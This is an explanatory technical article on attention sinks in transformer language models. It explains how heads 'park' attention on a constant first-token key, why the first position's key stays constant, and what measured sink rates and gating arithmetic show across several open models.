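# Attention parking: how attention heads abstain by attending to a constant key, and how to recognise it in activations

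## Why an attention head cannot put its attention nowhere

In attention parking, an attention head puts almost all its attention on one fixed target, usually the first token of the input, and so contributes almost nothing, or much the same vector each time. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one token of a text to another. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. The same head can park at some tokens and draw on particular earlier tokens at others. Parking exists because the arithmetic a head uses to combine information from tokens gives it no way to attend to nothing.

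### How a head computes its output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a vector kept for each token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the learned vector for that vocabulary entry. In each layer, several attention heads add to the stream in parallel, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, adds to it as well. Because components only add to the stream, a component with nothing to contribute at some token should add the zero vector there.

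Most presentations stack the results of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head, then adding up the heads' outputs, gives the same result. Each head therefore has its own output, whose size we can measure.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as the head receives it after a rescaling step called normalisation. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query stands for what the current token is looking for, the key is what queries match against, and the value is the content a token passes on when another token attends to it. For the token at $i$ and every visible token $j$, the head computes a score, the scaled dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the head's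 vectors. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This changes the scores but nothing in the argument below.) The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the output $h_i$ is $W_O$, the head's block of the output matrix, times the weighted sum of values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

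The sums stop at $i$ because models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) write the mask as minus infinity added to the score of every later token. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens drop out of the sums.

The mask makes the first position peculiar. Every later token can see it, while the first token sees only itself, gives itself a weight of exactly one, and takes in nothing from the rest of the text at any layer. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence token, the BOS token, in front of every input. Llama 2 does, as *From Attention to Activation* (2024) notes, whereas Qwen and Pythia do not, according to Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* With a BOS token in place, the first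 position holds the same token every time and sees nothing else, so each head computes the same key from it whatever text follows. (Models without a BOS token can reach nearly the same result by other means.)

### Two ways to write nothing

Softmax takes the exponential of each visible token's score, which is always positive, and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Every visible token therefore gets a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. A head can shift attention between tokens but cannot reduce the total.

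Low scores do not help either. If every score drops by the same number $c$, a factor $e^{-c}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the weights do not change. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a hundred tokens are visible and none of them matches the query, so all their scores are −50. Each token then gets a weight of 0.01, just as it would if all hundred matched perfectly, and the head adds the plain average of a hundred values to the residual stream. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* quotes Evan Miller, who called this a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed".

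$h_i$ can still be close to zero if the values in the weighted sum cancel, or if nearly all the weight falls on a value that is itself close to zero (or that $W_O$ maps close to zero, which has the same effect). Cancellation is difficult because all the weights are positive, so the values must point in opposing directions. The values also depend on the words, so each text would need a different balance of weights. Using a single token with a tiny value is much simpler, because one high score is enough and the other values then hardly matter.

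A bound makes the second route precise. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, suppose that a head puts a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ on position $s$ and that its output is no longer than $\delta$. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value, with all values measured in the same space as the output. The other tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the weight, so together they can add or cancel a vector of length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. What position $s$ contributes can therefore be no longer than $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, and dividing by its weight gives

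$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on $s$ and its output is exactly zero, the value at $s$ can be at most one nineteenth as long as the longest value among the positions the head can attend to. The value at $s$ must therefore be small when attention is concentrated there and the output is negligible, but concentrated attention alone does not imply this.

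Fesser and colleagues also tested which solution a head learns when a task requires it to output zero. They trained a single head on random vectors. The correct output was zero for vectors on one side of a fixed dividing plane and the input itself for the rest, so a head that always output zero would fail. In every run they tested, the head learned to direct attention from the zero-output vectors to one token whose value had shrunk towards zero, and it never learned to use cancellation instead. This toy setup has one layer and no causal mask, and it provides little evidence about how often heads in a large model need to write zero. It does suggest that gradient descent readily finds the small-value solution when a task requires zeros.

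### Parking, sinks and selective attention

A head **abstains** at a token when it adds either nothing or only a fixed vector to the residual stream there. Adding a fixed vector counts as abstaining because the vector contains no information about the text. At most, its presence can signal to later layers that the head abstained.

A **constant key** is a key vector that is the same, or nearly so, for every input the model receives. **Parking** means placing nearly all of a head's attention, at a given token, on a constant key. The same head can park at one token and not at the next. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the BOS token otherwise. The balance can also shift with the kind of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention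 Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues found a head in the middle of Llama 2-7B that is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. When they set its values to zero, the model's predictions on the code became much worse. They call a head "dormant" when it puts its attention on a token with a zero value. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also uses this case to explain how a head's output can vanish. The term "dormant" can make a temporary state sound like a fixed property of the head.

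An **attention sink** is a position that receives very high attention from many queries. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines a sink more narrowly, as a token that gets a great deal of attention while carrying little information. Fesser and colleagues define it by the attention weights alone and assume no mechanism. Their definition is better to work with because anyone can read the weights off a recording, whereas whether the token carries information is often disputed. A sink is therefore a pattern across many queries, while parking is what one head does at one token. A head that parks at most tokens will show a sink in its attention map, but a sink does not show that the head is abstaining, since the value at that position may be far from zero.

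In **selective attention**, unlike parking, the target depends on what the keys contain and the output varies with the content read. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 (9B) a series of sums with every answer one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5) and had it complete the next one. At the final equals sign, several late heads attended to the answers of the earlier sums. Replacing the outputs of six of these heads with outputs recorded on ordinary sums cut accuracy on the shifted task from 86% to zero. The model went back to normal addition, so its answer had depended on what those heads read.

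### How researchers came to notice it

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported this behaviour before it had a name. The paper examined all 144 attention heads of BERT, an early Google transformer that reads in both directions and has no causal mask. BERT's input contains a separator token after each stretch of text, and in layers 6 to 10 these separators received more than half of all attention. Most of the inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

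Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, when its own function does not apply. In one head, for example, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also computed how strongly BERT's training loss depends on each attention weight, and found that the weights on separators had little effect on the loss from layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high. They doubted another explanation, that separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to use, because over 90% of the attention from separators went to separators rather than to the text.

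In the same month, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reported the equivalent in a left-to-right model, GPT-2 small. On average 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads over 97% did. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis as uninformative, which was reasonable for a study of syntax. *From Attention to Activation* later found much the same in the larger GPT-2 Medium, where the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended key for 76% of query-head pairs.

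The name "attention sink" came from an engineering failure. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and the obvious way to save space in a long conversation is to drop the oldest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts the next token. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when they kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

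The softmax formula shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and all the other tokens a combined weight of 0.05. If the first token is deleted, the remaining weights must still sum to one, so each grows twentyfold. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens' value vectors, and many heads do this at once.

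Xiao and colleagues called the first tokens attention sinks and attributed the attention they receive to the sum-to-one rule, under which attention must go somewhere even when no key matches well. Whether the rule is the cause is a separate and harder question. According to MIT HAN Lab, the word comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with arrows coming in and none going out. The analogy fits a position with a tiny value vector, but it fits poorly when the value vector is large, because the position then passes its content on to every token that attends to it.

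### How common sinks are

The usual measure is the sink rate, which Gu and colleagues introduced. For each head, take the weight on the first position and average it over all $T$ queries in a text:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}.$$

The sink rate is the share of all heads in the model for which $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 but acknowledged that no principle dictates the number. They wanted a strict threshold at which the sink rate would not depend too much on the length of the text. Because some dependence remains, they recommend comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would have an $\alpha_1$ of about 0.07, a quarter of the threshold.

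With the BOS token present and texts of up to 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues measured a sink rate of 93.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.5% for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The rate was 90.3% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 96.1% for one with three billion.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. Barbero and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.8 and different prompts, found a sink rate of only 46.0% for the same Llama-3.1-8B, against 73.5% for the 70B model of that family and 78.3% for the 405B model. So about half the heads in the 8B model seem to favour the first token heavily without giving it nearly all their attention on average. An average weight of 0.3 on the first token may come from a head that parks fully at three tokens in ten and attends elsewhere at the other seven, or from one that gives the first token 0.3 at every step and never parks. The weights at individual tokens distinguish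 these two cases. The size of the head's output also depends on the value vector, which neither those weights nor the sink rate includes.

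## What makes a key constant

Parking needs a target that stays the same from one text to the next. For a given head in a given layer, write $k_j(T)$ for the key at position $j$ when the model reads text $T$. The key is constant if $k_j(T) = k_j(T')$ for every pair of texts, and nearly constant if the difference is small compared with the key's length. The comparison uses the key as $W_K$ produces it, before any rotation for position, because a key that moved from position 0 to position 8 would look different after rotation although its content was the same. (Most papers on this subject number positions from zero, so the first token sits at position 0 and its residual stream is $x_0$.)

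When a key is constant, its score depends only on the query and the distance between the two tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore compare the sink to a key bias, a fixed extra term in the attention computation.

### The closed recursion at position 0

Position 0 supplies a constant key because the first token attends only to itself, which means that each head simply passes on that token's own value. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, give a recursion for the step from one layer to the next. In compact form it is

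$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big((I + M_\ell)\,x_0^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $M_\ell$ adds up the products $W_O W_V$ of all the heads in layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's MLP. The formula leaves out normalisation and the addition of the MLP's output to the stream, but those steps also use nothing except $x_0$. No other token appears on the right-hand side. The activation at position 0 is therefore a fixed function, at every layer, of the embedding of whatever token stands there.

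With BOS in place, the value at position 0 is as constant as the key. Ruscio and colleagues checked this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The standard deviation of $x_0$ across prompts was exactly zero at every layer they measured, while the activation at the next position varied. An untrained model would give the same result, which follows from the mask alone, so a constant key is not evidence that any head uses it.

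The vector's length shows the effect of training. In Llama-3.2-3B, it grows from 1.13 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the typical length at later positions, and then barely changes until layer 20.

### How a varying first token can give nearly the same key

Qwen and Pythia don't use a BOS token, so position 0 holds whatever word or fragment comes first. The recursion still applies, but it starts from a different embedding each time. The key can be nearly constant only if the early layers map many different embeddings to nearly the same direction. Peng and colleagues traced how this happens by removing BOS from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that two transformer blocks, each an attention layer and an MLP, were enough. They call this mechanism the P0-Sink Circuit.

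It begins with attention in the first layer. Position 0 outputs its own value unmixed, whereas later positions output averages. Peng and colleagues model the values as unit vectors that share a direction $u$ and differ otherwise, $v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_i$, where the $s_i$ are independent random unit vectors at right angles to $u$. For attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the output is

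$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_i p_i v_i \Big\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

At position 0 the only attention weight is 1, so the squared length of the output is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and attention spread evenly over 16 tokens, it is about 0.30. The differences measured in Llama-3.1-8B were smaller but in the same direction, with the average output length falling from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64.

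The MLPs seem to respond more to the token-specific part of the attention output, which averaging shrinks, than to the output's overall length. Length alone is probably not the signal, since the outputs at positions 0 and 1 in Llama-3.2-1B had nearly equal lengths, 1.04 and 1.03. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took the attention output $o$ of a token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B and exaggerated its deviation from the average value $\mu$, replacing $o$ with $\mu + \lambda(o - \mu)$. The token turned into a sink as they raised $\lambda$, but not when they multiplied the whole output by the same $\lambda$.

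In Peng and colleagues' model, averaging removes the $s_i$ and leaves the shared direction $u$, so the unmixed output should be less stable in direction across inputs than the averaged output. They describe it as more stable. Consistent with the model, Li and colleagues found that, on random tokens, the attention output in an early layer of Llama-2-7B varied most at position 0. The constancy must therefore come from what the MLPs do next.

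In Llama-2-7B the decisive MLP is in the second layer. An MLP of this type computes two projections of its input for each hidden neuron, passes one through a gate and multiplies the two. Li and colleagues found a neuron, number 7890, with exceptionally large input weights. At position 0 the input lines up with the neuron's gate and the other projection is very large too, while later tokens leave the neuron almost inactive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that for such tokens the MLP's output on an affected channel (a coordinate of the residual stream) is approximately

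$$\lambda_\star \,(s_\star \cdot \tilde{x})^2 ,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised input, $s_\star$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda_\star$ is a large constant for that channel. The square makes the response steep, so a token three times as well aligned with $s_\star$ gets nine times the output. All the affected channels have nearly the same trigger direction, so they rise together and in nearly fixed proportions. At position 0, attention applies the same linear map to every first token, and according to Sun and colleagues this map steers the token towards $s_\star$.

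The resulting values are called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary definition, a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama-2-7B, neuron 7890 writes almost entirely to a few channels, such as channel 2533. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers add two to three orders of magnitude less to those channels, so the huge values persist until one or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding values of opposite sign.

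Normalisation then turns a huge vector into a fixed one. RMSNorm, the variant in these models, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. (A learned scale for each channel follows.) If channel $c$ dominates, the result is close to $\pm\sqrt{d}\,e_c$, where $e_c$ has a one in channel $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Applying $W_K$ to that vector picks out the weights attached to channel $c$, so up to scale

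$$k_0 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\;W_K e_c .$$

The right-hand side contains only weights. When several channels dominate, the key is a mixture of a few such vectors, and the mixture is stable because the channels stay in the same proportions to each other.

The key is only nearly constant, because the normalised vector retains some trace of the original token. Li and colleagues measured this vector in the layer after the amplification and found 1.26 in channel 2533, against an average magnitude of 0.0048 elsewhere. But Llama-2-7B has 4,096 channels, so the others together still make up at least 5% of the vector's squared length.

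Across 1,024 texts without BOS, Peng and colleagues found that the directions of $x_0$ in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity close to 1 with their mean after two layers. Sun and colleagues tested whether this depends on position or token identity by placing every vocabulary item at position 0. Massive activations appeared for 99.77% of items in Llama 3 8B, 98.40% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 99.93% in Qwen 3 8B, but rarely when the same items stood elsewhere. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. The layer where amplification takes place varies between models, and in Qwen 3 8B it is the seventh. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise locates the abrupt amplification in one layer, after which the first token's representation is highly consistent across inputs.

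### Massive activations are one source among several

Owen and colleagues tested whether the massive values depend on the input by replacing them with averages computed on other texts. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.13, whereas setting the values to zero raised it to 8,977. With BOS present, the values at position 0 cannot vary, so replacing them changes nothing. The test is therefore informative only for the other tokens with massive activations, such as full stops, which the study averaged separately.

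A model can also have sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7B models in which a function applied to each channel separately, Dynamic Tanh, took the place of normalisation. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink rate rose from 46% to 61%. Owen and colleagues made the same replacement in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and found that attention still concentrated, though less than before. They take this as evidence against normalisation having the key role. That fits the recursion, because a model with BOS has a constant key at position 0 however its layers normalise. The amplification is needed to erase differences between first tokens, and it may also help the key stand apart from others. It is not needed to hold a fixed token's key fixed. (A designer can also supply such a key directly as a learned parameter.)

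### Isolation works at other positions too

If position 0 is a sink because it is isolated from other tokens, isolating another token should create a second sink. Li and colleagues blocked the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it immediately became a sink in Llama-2-7B. The same intervention worked on a token in the middle of the text in Llama-3-8B.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this on five models by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, a condition they call self-concentration. They also ruled out one rival explanation, that the rotation at the first position is special. Giving the first key the rotation of a random later position lowered the sink rate in Llama-3.2-3B only from 92.2% to 91.3%. The table shows their results for the three models with a BOS token, on 64-token texts and with the usual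 threshold of 0.3.

| Sink rate | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, BOS in place | 93.2% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| First token, BOS removed | 93.1% | 92.2% | 3.4% |
| First token, BOS swapped with the sixteenth token | 91.8% | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Sixteenth token, when it is the swapped BOS | 76.0% | 43.1% | 63.8% |
| Sixteenth token, no BOS, forced to attend only to itself | 84.0% | 74.2% | 15.1% |

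In the two models without BOS, forced self-attention raised the sixteenth token's sink rate from zero to 50.9% (Qwen2-7B) and 47.0% (Pythia-1B). Intervening in only three early layers gave at least 90% of the full effect in every model, while the same change in middle or late layers had almost no effect. This is consistent with the circuit, which operates in the early layers.

Self-concentration is one way to keep a token's output unmixed. Kiya and colleagues argue that the real condition is "value non-mixing", which requires every value with non-zero weight to equal the token's own. The output is then that value times $W_O$. A text made of one repeated token satisfies this condition without any intervention, however the attention spreads.

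### Repeated tokens, or why constancy is not enough

Suppose a text repeats one token and the model encodes position only by rotating queries and keys. All positions start with the same embedding, so their values in the first layer are equal, and any weighted average of them is that same value. Every position therefore leaves the first layer with the same activation as position 0. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the closed recursion describes the entire text.

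A constant key can attract most of a head's attention only if it differs from the keys around it. Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a text made of one repeated token, and massive activations appeared at every position, but no position was a sink. The sink rate at the first token was zero in all five models they tested, because attention spread over dozens of identical keys. When they changed only the second token, the first token's sink rate in Llama-3.2-3B rose to 80.4%. The effect was weaker in Mistral and almost absent in Pythia-1B. Gu and colleagues had already found that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral on repeated tokens.

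Peng and colleagues also measured how repeating the first token up to eight times affects the loss on the rest of the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, eight copies of BOS raised the loss from 3.22 to 3.92, while eight copies of an ordinary first token raised it from 3.32 to 3.66. They conclude that the circuit's representation of position 0 is a more stable empty slot than the BOS embedding. Loss is a rather indirect measure of this, because it also depends on how the model handles input it rarely saw in training.

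### Qwen, where the first token varies

In Qwen-2.5-3B, the key at position 0 passes the test for being nearly constant, but not for being exactly constant. Ruscio and colleagues gave the model 300 prompts that differed only in their first token. For heads that park at position 0, they measured how much of the variation along the main direction of each head's output was explained by the first token's identity. It explained 91% and 86% in two layer 5 heads that gave position 0 almost all their attention.

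These figures show that the amplification leaves a readable trace of the first token. They do not measure how large the variation is, and it had to come from the first token because everything else was held fixed. A key can thus be constant enough to park on while the value at the same position still varies somewhat with the text.

### Mistral, where the sink depends on BOS

In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, the constant key evidently depends on the BOS embedding and hardly at all on being first in the sequence. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS, the sink rate fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, while the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The sink also moves with BOS. When Ruscio and colleagues put BOS at position 8, they found a head that gave that position an average attention weight of 0.94.

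A moved BOS no longer satisfies the recursion, because it can attend to the tokens before it. Its key could therefore vary with those tokens, though neither study measured how much it does. Sun and colleagues describe a mechanism for full stops and line breaks that may also apply to a moved BOS. The embeddings of these tokens lead many early heads to attend mostly to the token itself, whatever precedes it, so earlier tokens have little effect on it. In Mistral, Kiya and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the moved BOS before massive activations appeared there. At least in that early layer, the amplification described above cannot explain why heads attend to its key.

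Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between Mistral and Llama to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text. In long texts the first token falls outside this window, so they argue that Mistral never learned to build a sink from position alone. They did not train otherwise identical models with and without a window, and other evidence suggests that the window is not the whole explanation. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with ordinary causal attention and BOS always in first place, and its sink also vanished when they removed BOS at inference. Owen and colleagues report that without BOS, massive activations disappear in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models but only shrink in Gemma-3. Training with the same first token every time may put little pressure on a model to learn a mechanism that works for any token.

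Models trained without BOS also form a sink, though Barbero and colleagues found it slightly weaker than with BOS. Peng and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36.3% with BOS and 10.3% without. After 100 billion, it was 76.6% with BOS and 79.9% without, so BOS made the sink form faster but wasn't necessary for it.

### Two conflicting results on Llama

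The published results for Llama-3.2-1B seem to contradict each other. Ruscio and colleagues replaced BOS with a random uncommon token and report that the sink at position 0 disappeared, with a strength below 0.05. Peng and colleagues removed BOS from the same model and found a sink rate of 90.9% from the third layer on, compared with 91.5% when BOS was present.

Both designs put an ordinary token in the first position, so the interventions differ less than their names suggest. The metrics differ more, since Ruscio and colleagues take the head in a given layer with the highest average attention to a given position, while Peng and colleagues use the sink rate with a threshold of 0.3. But this difference cannot explain the conflict, because if the strongest head in a layer averages below 0.05, no head in that layer exceeds 0.3 and the sink rate must be zero.

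The choice of layer could explain the difference between the two results. Peng and colleagues give averages over all 16 layers, over all but the first, and over all but the first two. Subtracting these shows that with BOS, about 64% of heads in the first layer and nearly all in the second passed the threshold, while without it practically none in either layer did. The sink would therefore appear suppressed if measured in either of those layers, but restored if measured in the third. Ruscio and colleagues do not state which layer their replacement result comes from. Their texts were also longer, 256 tokens against 64, but that should lower the averages only moderately.

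Uncommon tokens might fail to set off the amplification, but this seems unlikely as a general explanation because 99.77% of the vocabulary set it off in Llama 3 8B, though nobody ran that probe on the 1B model. Some of Ruscio and colleagues' other figures are also hard to reconcile with a sink that needs BOS. When they moved BOS to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary token left at position 0 still had a strength of 0.59. For Mistral, they report 0.27 with BOS in place and only "below 0.40" with a random token, which does not show suppression.

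On balance, the evidence supports Peng and colleagues on the Llama models, since Kiya and colleagues got much the same result on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with a different intervention. Repeating the random-token replacement on Llama-3.2-1B and reporting the sink rate for each layer would settle the question.

It is still unclear why Llama has a route that works without BOS. Peng and colleagues propose that models develop one when BOS stays visible throughout training. But BOS was always visible in the model that Barbero and colleagues trained, and that model lost its sink. That model and Llama differ in scale, training data and perhaps how consistently BOS came first, and no experiment has yet separated these factors.

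## What a parked head writes

A sink with massive activations in one dominant channel $c$ has a nearly constant value for the same reason that its key is nearly constant. The value is close to $\pm\sqrt{d}\,W_V e_c$, the earlier formula for the key with $W_V$ in place of $W_K$. Because these are different learned matrices, a head can have large weights for channel $c$ in $W_K$ and tiny ones in $W_V$, so that the sink passes on almost nothing despite having some of the largest activations in the network. A head can also have larger weights for $c$ in $W_V$, in which case the sink passes on a fixed vector.

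### A mixture of two vectors

Take one head at one token. Let $a$ be its attention weight on the sink and $v_s$ the sink value, with all values measured after multiplication by $W_O$, so that they lie in the same space as the head's output $o$. The other tokens share a weight of $1-a$. Dividing their weights by $1-a$ makes them sum to one again, and the average of the other values under these renormalised weights is

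$$r = \sum_{j \neq s} \frac{A_j}{1-a}\, v_j .$$

This is exactly what the head would write if someone deleted the sink. The actual output is

$$o = a\,v_s + (1-a)\,r = v_s + (1-a)(r - v_s).$$

In the right-hand form, the output starts at the sink value and moves a fraction $1-a$ of the way towards $r$. It moves one hundredth of the way when the weight on the sink is 0.99, and halfway when the weight is 0.5.

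The formula is exact and holds for any position $s$. It becomes informative when $v_s$ is constant, because only $a$ and $r$ then depend on the text. If a head has several sinks, $a$ is their total weight and $v_s$ is the weighted average of their values, which is constant only if the weights keep the same proportions.

### The sink as a gate

How far the output moves depends on a comparison of scores. Write $z_j$ for the score of token $j$ at the current query, and define the log-sum-exp of all scores except the sink's as

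$$L = \log \sum_{j \neq s} e^{z_j}.$$

The softmax formula then gives

$$1 - a = \frac{e^{L}}{e^{L} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(L - z_s)}} = \sigma(L - z_s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. It is already down to 0.01 when $L$ is 4.6 below the sink score, and up to 0.99 when $L$ is 4.6 above it.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this expression in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and call $1-a$ an implicit gate. They assume the sink value is close to zero, which reduces the output to $(1-a)\,r$, the head's reading multiplied by the gate. Some recent models instead multiply each head's output by an explicit sigmoid gate, which uses only the current token. The implicit gate also depends on the keys, and the same attention scores that open it also determine the reading $r$.

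The quantity $L$ behaves like a soft maximum. If one score is far above the rest, $L$ is close to that score. If $n$ keys all have the same score $z$, then $L = z + \log n$. Either one strong match or many keys with unremarkable scores can therefore open the gate.

### A worked example, and what length does to it

Suppose a query can attend to 1,000 ordinary keys with score 0 and a sink with score 11.5. The exponentials of the ordinary scores add up to 1,000, while the sink's exponential is about 98,700, so the sink gets 0.99 of the attention. If we add one key that matches the query, with a score of 13, its exponential is about 442,000. That key gets 0.82 of the attention, and the sink's share falls to 0.18. The table also includes a weaker match and a longer text.

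| Ordinary keys (score 0) | Sink score | Matching key's score | Weight on sink | Weight on match | Weight on ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | no match | 0.990 | – | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 8 | 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 13 | 0.182 | 0.816 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | no match | 0.497 | – | 0.503 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13 | 0.154 | 0.690 | 0.156 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | no match | 0.990 | – | 0.010 |
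| 100,000 | 16.1 | 13 | 0.948 | 0.043 | 0.010 |

The sink sets a threshold, as the key with score 8 shows. Without a sink, this key would get 0.75 of the attention, because the exponential of its score is three times the sum for all the ordinary keys. With the sink, it gets 0.03. The sink suppresses weak matches that softmax would otherwise amplify, and a match must score roughly as high as the sink to get half the attention.

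The threshold does not adjust itself to the length of the text. With 100,000 ordinary keys and no match, the same sink score holds only about half the attention, although no key has become any more relevant. To keep a weight of $a$ against $n$ ordinary keys with score 0, the sink needs a score of

$$z_s = \log n + \log \frac{a}{1-a},$$

so a hundred times as many keys require an extra 4.6. If the sink's score does rise to 16.1, the head parks as firmly as before, but the match with score 13 now receives only 0.04. No single sink score handles both lengths if the other scores stay where they are. Multiplying every score by 1.4, as a longer query vector would, solves both problems in this example. The sink again holds 0.99 when there is no match, and the match, now at 18.2, gets 0.89 when there is one.

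The harm done by the lost weight depends on $r$. Suppose the sink value is zero and the other values are unit vectors with half their length along a shared direction, as in the previous section's model. The plain average of many such vectors has a length of about 0.5, so the length of the head's output without a match grows from 0.005 with 1,000 keys to 0.25 with 100,000. This average hardly changes between texts, so the head adds something closer to an unwanted constant than to stray content. If the ordinary scores are uneven, the average favours some tokens, and the head adds some of their content to its output.

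The example gives every ordinary key the same score at any distance, but scores in real heads can depend on distance. Ruscio and colleagues consider the case in which they depend only on the distance between tokens. The denominator of the softmax then adds one term for each additional token, but it approaches a limit if the terms shrink fast enough with distance. If an ordinary key's exponential started at 1 and halved every 700 tokens, the total for ordinary keys would never exceed about 1,010, and a sink with a score of 11.5 would keep 0.99 of the attention in a text of any length. This only works if the sink's own score does not fall with distance, because a sink at position 0 is always the most distant token. A sliding window limits this total more directly by capping the number of visible keys.

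### Silence, a bias or a leak

If $v_s$ is close to zero and $a$ is close to one, the head adds almost nothing. When a match appears, the head outputs $(1-a)\,r$, a scaled copy of what it reads.

If $v_s$ is a fixed vector of appreciable length, a parked head adds that vector at every token where it parks. Later layers can learn weights that compensate for it, as they would for the bias $b$ in a linear layer $Wx + b$. Fesser and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every token also doesn't change the differences between tokens. The normalisation that follows will rescale those differences, however.

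With a bias, a departure from the constant can itself be a signal, because when the head stops parking it withdraws part of $v_s$ as well as adding part of $r$. If $r$ has no component along $v_s$, the output's component in that direction is $a$ times the length of $v_s$. In the worked example, it drops from 0.99 to 0.18 of that length when the match arrives. A later layer could detect the match from this drop alone, even if the matching token's value were tiny. With a silent sink, such a match would look the same as no match. This follows from the formula, but whether trained models use it is an empirical question.

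A head leaks when it parks only part of its attention. With a weight of 0.9 on a zero-valued sink, it writes a tenth of $r$. This output is short, but its direction depends entirely on the text. If one other token holds most of the remaining weight, the head copies that token's value at up to a tenth of its length, and a later component sensitive to that direction could still use it.

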